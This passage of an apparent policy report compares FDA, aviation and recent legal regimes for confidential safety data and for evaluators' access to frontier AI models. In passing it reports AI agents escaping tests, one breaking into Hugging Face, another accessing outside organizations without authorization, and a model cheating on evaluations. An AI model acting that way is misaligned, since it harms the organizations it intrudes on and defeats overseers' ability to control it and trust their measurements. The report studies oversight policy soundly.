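| Contractors | Whatever they need for their work for the FDA | A written agreement on security, and the same penalties as employees |
| Other federal agencies | Confidential records, but trade secrets only where the statutes allow | A written agreement not to pass them on without the FDA's permission |
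| State and foreign officials | Confidential commercial information, but manufacturing secrets only with the owner's written permission | A written promise of secrecy, proof of the legal authority to keep it, and either the owner's consent or a public-health reason |
| Visiting state and foreign scientists | Trade secrets too, if a joint review or training requires them | Work on FDA premises, no disqualifying financial interest, and FDA control of the material |
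| Congressional committees | All records | A request from the chair |

The terms for visiting scientists closely resemble those for embedded AI evaluators, except that the drug company can't cancel the visit. Under terms like those for contractors, a government institute could hire an organization like METR, whose staff would then face legal penalties for leaks. A developer would no longer have to rely on a nonprofit's ability to pay damages. But FDA contractors may use the data only in their work for the agency, so METR would probably lose its freedom to publish.

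Companies can also object before the FDA releases their records. They can mark information as confidential when they submit it, and the marking expires after ten years. If someone requests marked records that the FDA thinks it may have to release, the company normally has ten working days to object. If the FDA rejects the objection, the company has another five working days to go to court.

### The Pfizer records

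The FDA approved Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine on August 23, 2021. Four days later, Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency, a group that wanted to examine the evidence, requested the records. Under FDA rules, once a vaccine is licensed, its safety and effectiveness data are "immediately available for public disclosure unless extraordinary circumstances are shown", as quoted in the Justice Department's *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA* (2023). But the FDA first had to read every page and remove trade secrets and personal details.

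The FDA offered to release about 12,000 pages over several months and 500 a month after that, according to the Justice Department's *Child.'s Health Def. v. FDA* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2022) instead ordered it to release 55,000 pages every 30 days. The same court (2023) later put the expected total at 450,000 pages. Releasing them all would take about 73 years on the FDA's proposed schedule and a little over eight months at the rate the court ordered.

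The job took longer than that because the estimate was far too low. By December 2024 the FDA had released 1,200,874 pages, according to *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2024). Releasing them at the rate the FDA offered would have taken 200 years. The agency had also held back the file on the vaccine's emergency authorization, which contained about a million more pages. The court refused to postpone that file's release indefinitely and kept a deadline of June 30, 2025 (*Opinion and Order*, 2025).

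The FDA's offer was more reasonable than it sounds. A federal court in Washington considered 500 pages a month typical, even for requests of great public interest. The office responsible had about ten regular staff when the case began, and the FDA (2022) estimated that meeting the order would cost at least $4 million to $5 million. A second order, for more COVID-19 vaccine records, brought the total to about 5.7 million pages. According to the Justice Department's *Informed Consent Action Network v. FDA* (2024), another court then let the FDA pause part of a different group's case because of this workload.

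Much of the delay came from separating trade secrets from public data after the company had submitted them together. An AI regulator could avoid this by requiring two copies at the outset, one complete and one with the secrets removed and each cut explained. Reviewers would still need to check the cuts, but they would not have to do all the sorting themselves when the first request arrived.

### What independent researchers found in the Tamiflu reports

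The case of Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, shows why outsiders might want the full records even after a regulator has read them. In a 2003 article funded by Roche, Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in journals. Governments spent heavily on pandemic stockpiles, partly because they expected the drug to prevent serious complications.

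In 2009, researchers at Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, tried to verify the claim but couldn't do so from the published articles. They asked Roche for its clinical study reports, the long internal accounts that companies prepare for regulators. Roche at first supplied only parts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, released some reports in 2011, and Roche provided full ones in 2013 after a public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*.

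In the 2014 Cochrane review, Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting. It seemed to reduce pneumonia in trials with loosely reported diagnoses, but the effect was not significant in trials that recorded the diagnosis in more detail, a comparison that a reader of a short journal article could not have made.

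Researchers still disagreed after they had the full data. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues, funded indirectly by Roche, analyzed individual patients' data and found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. Cochrane had counted everyone who received treatment, since doctors often have to prescribe before a test confirms the infection. Either choice is defensible, but the full data let outsiders see that the dispute was about which patients to count.

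The FDA never approved a claim that Tamiflu prevents serious bacterial complications, and the drug's American label states that nobody has shown that it does. Access to confidential data therefore helped the FDA reach a careful judgment, but other governments and doctors still relied on the more optimistic published article. This supports Cotra's argument that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions.

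### Publishing the trials, or publishing the objections

In 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request. The policy covers withdrawn and rejected applications as well as approved drugs. The company prepares the public version and must justify each commercial redaction it proposes. The EMA makes the final decision, and it does not generally treat clinical results as commercially confidential. Details that could identify patients are removed separately.

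Publishing this much takes staff, and the EMA suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It began to restart publication only in 2023. It also has not carried out its plan to release individual patients' data, so researchers get the company's full report but can't rerun every calculation.

The FDA usually keeps an ordinary drug's full trial reports confidential, although its rules for vaccines allow more disclosure. In 2018 it started a pilot to publish parts of such reports with the companies' consent, but only one drug was included. The FDA must publish its own reviews, including disagreements among the reviewers, within 30 days of approving a new kind of drug. An outsider can therefore read why a statistician objected without seeing the data behind the objection.

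Refusals were harder to learn about, because the FDA generally left it to companies to describe the letters refusing approval. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with what companies had told the public. The press releases contained only about 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

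In July 2025, the FDA published about 200 letters in which it had declined to approve drugs that it later approved. It added 89 in September, many of them about drugs that were still unapproved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Staff remove trade secrets before publication. The letters disclose less than the EMA does, because they give the reviewers' objections but not the full trial report. However, they are much cheaper to publish, and they make it easy to catch a misleading press release. CAISI could do something similar for American models by publishing a page or two on what it found and whether the developer had fixed it, provided the developer had agreed in advance.

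### An FDA for AI?

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, applied the idea to large general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It wanted regulators to examine the safety evidence themselves, require approval at several points in a model's development, and pay for the work with compulsory fees from developers.

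Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a well-known history of the FDA. The two argue that approval suits frontier AI poorly in several respects. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms are, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to help.

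A frontier model is harder to define as a product than a pill with fixed ingredients, because its developer can change its filters overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks. The FDA requires drug companies to report changes and get approval for major ones in advance, but an AI developer may make more changes in a month than a drug manufacturer makes in years. The FDA also usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, by which time a frontier model might have a successor.

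Measuring a model's abilities may be the harder problem. A drug trial can count deaths or days of fever, but METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. An agency that could refuse approval would have to defend such an estimate in court.

Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. But the FDA also requires a company to submit animal results, manufacturing information and trial plans before it first gives a drug to people, and the agency can impose a "clinical hold" that stops the trial. A similar check before a new model gets wide access to its developer's systems would probably be more useful than a long review at launch.

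Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Their concern is reasonable given CAISI's small budget. The FDA gets part of its funding from fees that drug companies pay under a 1992 law. A company that dislikes a reviewer can't withhold the fee, but critics suspect that the money makes the agency too eager to please the industry.

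### What works without the power to refuse

Much of the FDA's practice doesn't depend on its power to keep a drug off the market. A voluntary agreement could borrow the narrow definition of a trade secret, the expiry date on confidential markings, and the EMA's rule that a company must justify each redaction while someone else decides whether to allow it. A government institute could publish its reviewers' reasoning, including their disagreements. A law could also make developers disclose results without requiring approval before they release a model, subject to the constitutional limits on revealing data that companies submit to regulators.

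The duty to submit everything is harder to copy. Arden could usefully promise Marlow a list of every safety test it had run on a model, including abandoned ones, but Marlow would have trouble discovering an omission and could do little about one except publish it or sue. The FDA can send inspectors to compare a drug company's submission with the original records, and the company has to satisfy the agency before it earns anything from the drug.

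A regulator's power to refuse approval also determines when problems get fixed. A drug company that receives a complete response letter must address the objections before it can sell the drug. OpenAI, by contrast, could release GPT-5.5 before UK AISI had properly tested the repaired safeguards. Better confidentiality rules would not have changed that, because the institute already knew about the flaw but had no authority to delay the launch.

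## How aviation protects confidential safety data

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to approve an aircraft design, much as the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. But an approved aircraft may fly for decades, and many of the small mistakes that could cause a crash leave nothing for an inspector to find. The FAA learns about many of them only because pilots and airlines volunteer the information. To encourage this reporting, the law protects much of the information from public disclosure, and separate FAA rules limit its use for punishment.

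Protected sharing gives the regulator information it would otherwise never get. People often confuse it with delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, and the regulator may see less of the design than if it did the work itself. The Boeing 737 MAX disaster involved delegation, so it is not evidence against protected sharing.

### One pilot's report

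In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes mistakenly flying through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport. The controller had said to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and Accascina heard permission to enter. Accascina then reported the incident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA funds.

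Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot qualifies for protection from penalties only by filing a report with NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned of it or should have. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved. It sends the pilot the time-stamped strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, which becomes the only proof of who filed the report because NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report.

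The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports or use them in enforcement. If it learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot produces the strip. The pilot avoids these penalties only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

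The waiver is therefore valuable to a pilot only because the FAA might learn of the violation some other way. A pilot who was certain that nobody had noticed would have no penalty to fear, so the only reason to file would be concern for safety.

### What the reports have fixed

The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

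NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard. In 2023, for example, it warned that a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. A crew could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA confirmed the mismatch and expected to correct the charts by October 5.

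These totals do not measure how dangerous flying is, because pilots choose whether to report and the waiver encourages them to report minor violations. Under 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA cannot order corrections, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Receiving good data does not guarantee that the regulator will use it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but had neither analyzed it sufficiently nor acted in time.

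### Flight recorders and pooled data

Pilots can report only what they notice, so airlines also run flight-data monitoring programs, which routinely analyze the digital records of ordinary flights. A landing approach that was too fast shows up in the data even if the crew saw nothing wrong. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

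A separate law, 49 U.S.C. 40123, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, keeps the data confidential. It forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily submitted safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's duties. In 2024, Congress extended the ban to third parties that receive the information from the FAA, so outside contractors can work on the data but may not disclose it.

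14 CFR Part 193, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, sets out the detailed rules. Anyone, including an airline or manufacturer, can propose a program, and the FAA normally publishes the proposal for comment before it designates the information as protected. In an urgent case, it can designate the information without first seeking comment, usually for no more than 60 days. The FAA refuses Freedom of Information Act requests for protected information and releases it under subpoena only if the submitter agrees or a court orders it. If the FAA later withdraws the protection, information already submitted stays protected. An AI developer worried about a change of government might want the same assurance.

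Exceptions to Part 193 keep companies from using it to hide information. The rule covers only information submitted voluntarily, so it does not protect what a company must submit by law or contract. It also does not protect the same information if the FAA learns it from another source. The FAA can disclose protected information to correct a continuing danger or to support a criminal investigation. Part 193 does not restrict enforcement, so the flight-data programs needed their own rule.

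The statute also does not protect an airline's own copies in court. After a 2006 crash at Lexington, Kentucky, a federal judge refused to let the airline withhold voluntary safety reports from the plaintiffs' lawyers, because the law restricts only what the FAA may disclose.

The largest collection of this data is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, has analyzed the data since the start. According to ASIAS, each company still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can view it directly. MITRE removes identifying details and combines pilots' reports with flight-recorder and radar data to reconstruct what happened. Airlines can then compare their own figures with an industry-wide norm.

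The program began with four airlines. Fifteen years later it had 46, covering over 99% of US airline operations, according to McCollum in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. One study looked at cockpit warnings of high ground that pilots considered false or too cautious. Pilots who often get false warnings can learn to ignore real ones. The analysts combined several sources of data and identified why the warnings went off when aircraft were in no danger.

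| Channel | Who submits | Who holds the raw data | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Individuals, mostly pilots | NASA, until it destroys the original | A searchable database of selected reports, a newsletter and studies |
| Flight-data monitoring | An airline's aircraft, automatically | The airline | Almost nothing |
| ASIAS | Airlines and other companies | MITRE, on the companies' behalf | Mostly general findings; detailed benchmarks go to participants |

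An outside researcher can learn a lot from NASA's database about how pilots misread charts, but cannot use any of these channels to find out whether a particular airline is safe. Accepting that limit in exchange for candor is reasonable when the FAA can inspect the airline itself. The same limit would matter much more in AI, where outsiders usually want to know about one company's model.

### When company employees certify for the regulator

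Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals and organizations. A large manufacturer may have a unit of employees who do this work. The FAA and the company first agree on how the company will show that the design meets each requirement, and the FAA decides which findings its own engineers will make. For the rest, the company's engineers run the tests, and a member of the unit checks the results against the rules and approves them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA relies on these approvals when it certifies the whole design. It could not easily hire enough specialists to do all the work itself. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had around 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

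The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In Boeing's early safety analysis, the software could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set it off. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

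The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know either. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived them, although a jury acquitted the only one charged. Pilots' manuals left the software out. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

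In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. A House committee found that some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing had known about the test, but nobody told the FAA. These employees had full access to Boeing's confidential information but depended on the company for their salaries and promotions.

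The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must approve each member of a company's certification unit, and managers may not interfere with the unit's work. Before delegating findings on critical new features, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. But in 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's structure still allowed retaliation against unit members, particularly through pay.

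A testing institute as small as CAISI might well be tempted to let a developer's staff certify their own models. The duty to report changes would be useful even if the institute didn't delegate certification. If Arden tells Marlow on Monday that a filter blocks certain requests, then weakens it on Thursday, Marlow's report will be wrong when it appears. Their contract should require Arden to correct anything it has told Marlow that is no longer true.

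### Would protected sharing work for frontier AI?

Aviation's success depends partly on who holds the data. NASA cannot punish a pilot and does not compete with any airline. The FAA gave NASA the job of collecting reports in 1975 because it thought people would report more to NASA than to the FAA. Frontier AI could probably find a similarly neutral holder. MITRE already has experience holding confidential safety data, and four competing developers trusted METR with non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report.

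Anonymity is much harder to reproduce for frontier AI because there are so few developers. A report that a crew misread a chart could have come from any of dozens of airlines, but a report that a frontier model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face could have come only from OpenAI. Averages also hide little in a small group. One of ASIAS's 46 airlines could learn only the average of the other 45 from a pooled figure. If three AI developers pool their rates of monitoring failures, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the average of the other two, and if only two pool their rates, each learns the other's exactly.

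Unlike airlines that fly the same aircraft, developers also have different models, training methods and monitoring systems, so a repair at one company may not work at another. But their problems overlap enough to make sharing useful, since jailbreaks often transfer between models and several companies have had agents escape from tests. A reader commenting on Accascina's article observed that Anthropic began checking its own logs for such escapes only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. This resembles the TWA case, except that the warning reached Anthropic because OpenAI had gone public.

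Businesses that use AI agents may resemble airlines more closely than developers do. Thousands of companies run agents built on a few models, so removing a company's name from a report could hide who sent it. The report would still have to identify the model, as NASA's reports identify the type of aircraft. Developers should not expect anonymity in their customers' reports, just as Boeing cannot expect it when a pilot reports a fault in a 737.

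Reports of incidents inside the leading developers would have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity. Recipients could promise not to use a report in a lawsuit or for commercial advantage, even if everyone could guess its source. A third party could also wait until two companies had reported the same kind of failure and then describe only what the reports had in common, but the delay could be dangerous if other companies were about to make the same mistake.

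Among these conditions, AI most clearly lacks a regulator that keeps its other powers. A pilot's report doesn't stop the FAA from investigating what a controller saw, and the reporting program doesn't replace mandatory reports. In the US, no federal agency has comparable authority over a frontier developer's internal testing. Most incidents in that testing also have no witness like the controller, because outsiders notice only if an agent reaches their systems. A promise of leniency gives a developer little reason to report something that nobody else is likely to discover. A company might also label embarrassing facts "voluntary safety information" to keep them from evaluators, so any AI version needs Part 193's rule that the same facts obtained from another source stay unprotected.

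### The AI schemes so far

In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the clearest imitation of aviation's approach. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example. Members would report any incident in which an AI system got into someone else's computers without permission or exposed confidential information, as well as certain near misses. Operators would have to report an incident even if they believed the target was simulated.

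According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve prompts, records of what the agent did, and its permissions. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent, which can record everything it does, to a flight recorder. This evidence could be more useful to an investigator than the company's own account.

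SAFE offers companies no legal protection for what they report. The alliance expects them to take part anyway, as they already do when they share information about cyberattacks. Accascina mainly objects that no public body like NASA would hold the reports, since governments could take part only as observers. Accascina also wants the lessons published by default, with the company involved free to point out specific risks but not to decide alone whether publication is safe. That seems right, because a company can easily believe that publishing something is dangerous when it would only be embarrassing.

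SAFE had no reports by early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the proposal came out. Without them, the scheme would miss many of the incidents that evaluators most want to understand.

MITRE started an earlier scheme in 2024. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes the scheme as a group of trusted contributors who exchange anonymized data on real incidents, and compares it directly with ASIAS. MITRE's announcements do not include the number of reports received, so it is hard to tell whether companies use the scheme.

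The leading developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal duties to report. The warning is fair, since a company may share less if every message could start an investigation. But the forum's members are the companies whose incidents would be reported, and outside evaluators have no evident way to see what they share.

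So far, the public has learned more from developers that disclosed incidents under their own names. OpenAI revealed six in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But a developer that discloses voluntarily still decides which incidents to reveal and when. Airlines do not have that choice under NASA's system, because any pilot, mechanic or flight attendant can file a report without asking their employer. An AI scheme could copy this by letting a developer's engineers and embedded evaluators report directly to the third party, with a clause in their confidentiality agreements permitting it.

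## Writing access into law

Under voluntary arrangements, developers can refuse access and often choose their evaluators. A statute can remove that discretion. Some recent AI laws do so, but others mostly require developers to describe what they already do voluntarily.

### What a drafter has to decide

The right to demand access could go to a regulator, an auditor whom the law requires the developer to hire, or a researcher who passes a vetting process. A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it may lack the skilled staff to use its right. Private auditors can probably hire faster, but a developer that picks and pays its own auditor has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They base this on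 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies.

The drafter also has to define what the right of access covers. A right to documents gives the regulator whatever the company wrote down, while a right to the model lets it run new tests. Naming training logs, monitoring systems and staff interviews separately is safer, because a company's lawyers will read the list narrowly. The drafter must then specify the stage at which the duty to give access begins. A law about products on sale may not cover internal testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

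A law can protect secrets by letting officials see everything and punishing them if they leak, as US drug law does. It can also let the company black out parts of a document before anyone else reads it, but this hides the secret from the evaluator as well as from rivals.

Refusing access also has to cost a company more than complying. Suppose an inspection of Arden's training logs would delay a product that earns $10 million a day. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, Arden would save money by refusing the inspection and paying the fine. A fine that grows with revenue, or a ban on selling the model, is much harder to treat as a business expense.

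### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general right of access to frontier models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. The office can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights,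 but "technical means" is probably broad enough to cover white-box tests on the developer's own servers. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so an outside evaluator could one day get access under a legal order instead of at the developer's invitation.

Developers can't refuse access on the grounds that the material is a trade secret. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone who works for it to keep such material confidential. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it against theft, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Drug regulation takes the same approach and has the same drawback for the public. Article 78 doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, so outsiders could learn less from a compulsory test than from one of METR's voluntary reviews.

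A developer that withholds documents or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, as Stan reported when the powers took effect (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The weak point is the EU's capacity to carry out the evaluations. The unit responsible for them had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It is about the size of METR and would have to cover every large model sold in the EU.

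### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent model theft, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Some later reports confused these safety requests with the copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies.

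According to Euractiv, if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine only if it doesn't answer that one.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews story, links the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had already found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Its legal power to request more gave it an advantage over Redwood Research, which could only ask again when OpenAI withheld the size of its training run.

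Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models were in internal testing. The argument for coverage is that a company selling frontier models in the EU must manage their systemic risks, and poor containment during testing is evidence about how it manages them. That argument seems stronger for a company's general security practices than for a research model it never sells. Lawmakers elsewhere could avoid the dispute by starting the duty when training begins, or when a developer first gives a model access to its internal systems.

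The Commission has therefore used its legal power to seek information. It has not announced any use of Article 92 to get access to a model, or any fine for refusing access.

Access also won't help much if the company decides what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that developers partly wrote. For example, a company that stops testing has judged how much evidence is enough, but no rule requires it to disclose that judgment as a decision. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices that would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. An Article 91 request could cover the same information now, but the public would not see the answers.

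### A duty to bring in outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. It leaves the details to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. It makes two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still could not appoint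 one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, since few organizations can test a frontier model for biological risks and repeating every test for a minor update would be wasteful. But under the exception for minor updates, the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one, which is close to the question an outside evaluator would answer. The exception for failed searches has a worse flaw, because Arden could offer a contract that lets it veto publication and, after every serious evaluator refused, report that nobody suitable was available. The AI Office should ask to see the terms the developer offered.

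The office is already working to define "qualified" and "independent". After a workshop with 19 organizations in July, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* set out plans to score evaluators on both criteria. An evaluator should know the relevant field and be free of the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. A low score could make it harder for a developer to satisfy the code by hiring a consultant inclined to favor it.

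A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what they should be able to publish, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether reports should state how redactions affect the conclusions. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing the EU's own safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. EU staff would have a stronger claim to stay than evaluators invited by a developer, but 36 of them could not cover many companies.

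### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives outside evaluators no right of access. Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that none were.

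The law handles secrets better than many private contracts do. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general later investigates. California's emergency office also receives confidential summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, so the state learns something about systems that nobody outside the company can buy.

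The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the law's top category. The lawsuit may matter more than the fine to a company that cares about its reputation.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Charnock and colleagues quote this provision and list it among existing regulatory requirements. An evaluator planning to rely on the audit would need to check when the duty takes effect. The word "retain" means that the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

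The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, but the developer writes the framework. If Arden promises in its framework to test for hacking once a year, an auditor can confirm that Arden ran the test and approve the result, even though a year is far too long between tests. The auditor would catch a company that broke its published promises, but to identify weak promises, the auditor would also need legal authority to judge the framework against an outside standard.

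New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the act does not require an outside audit. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

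Any of these state laws could end up in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could also override them.

| Law | Who gets access | To what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, information and the model | In force; information requests sent, no model evaluation announced |
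| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Evaluators the developer appoints | The model, with enough information and time to test it | Applies to companies that signed |
| California SB 53 | The public and, for some reports, state officials | Frameworks, release reports and incident reports | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Evidence of compliance with the law | Listed by Charnock and colleagues as a regulatory requirement |
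| New York RAISE Act | The public and a state office | Frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment places a limit on American drafters that has no exact counterpart in the EU. It forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

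Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency expensive safety data to get approval for its pesticides. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and could release much of the health and safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each piece of data.

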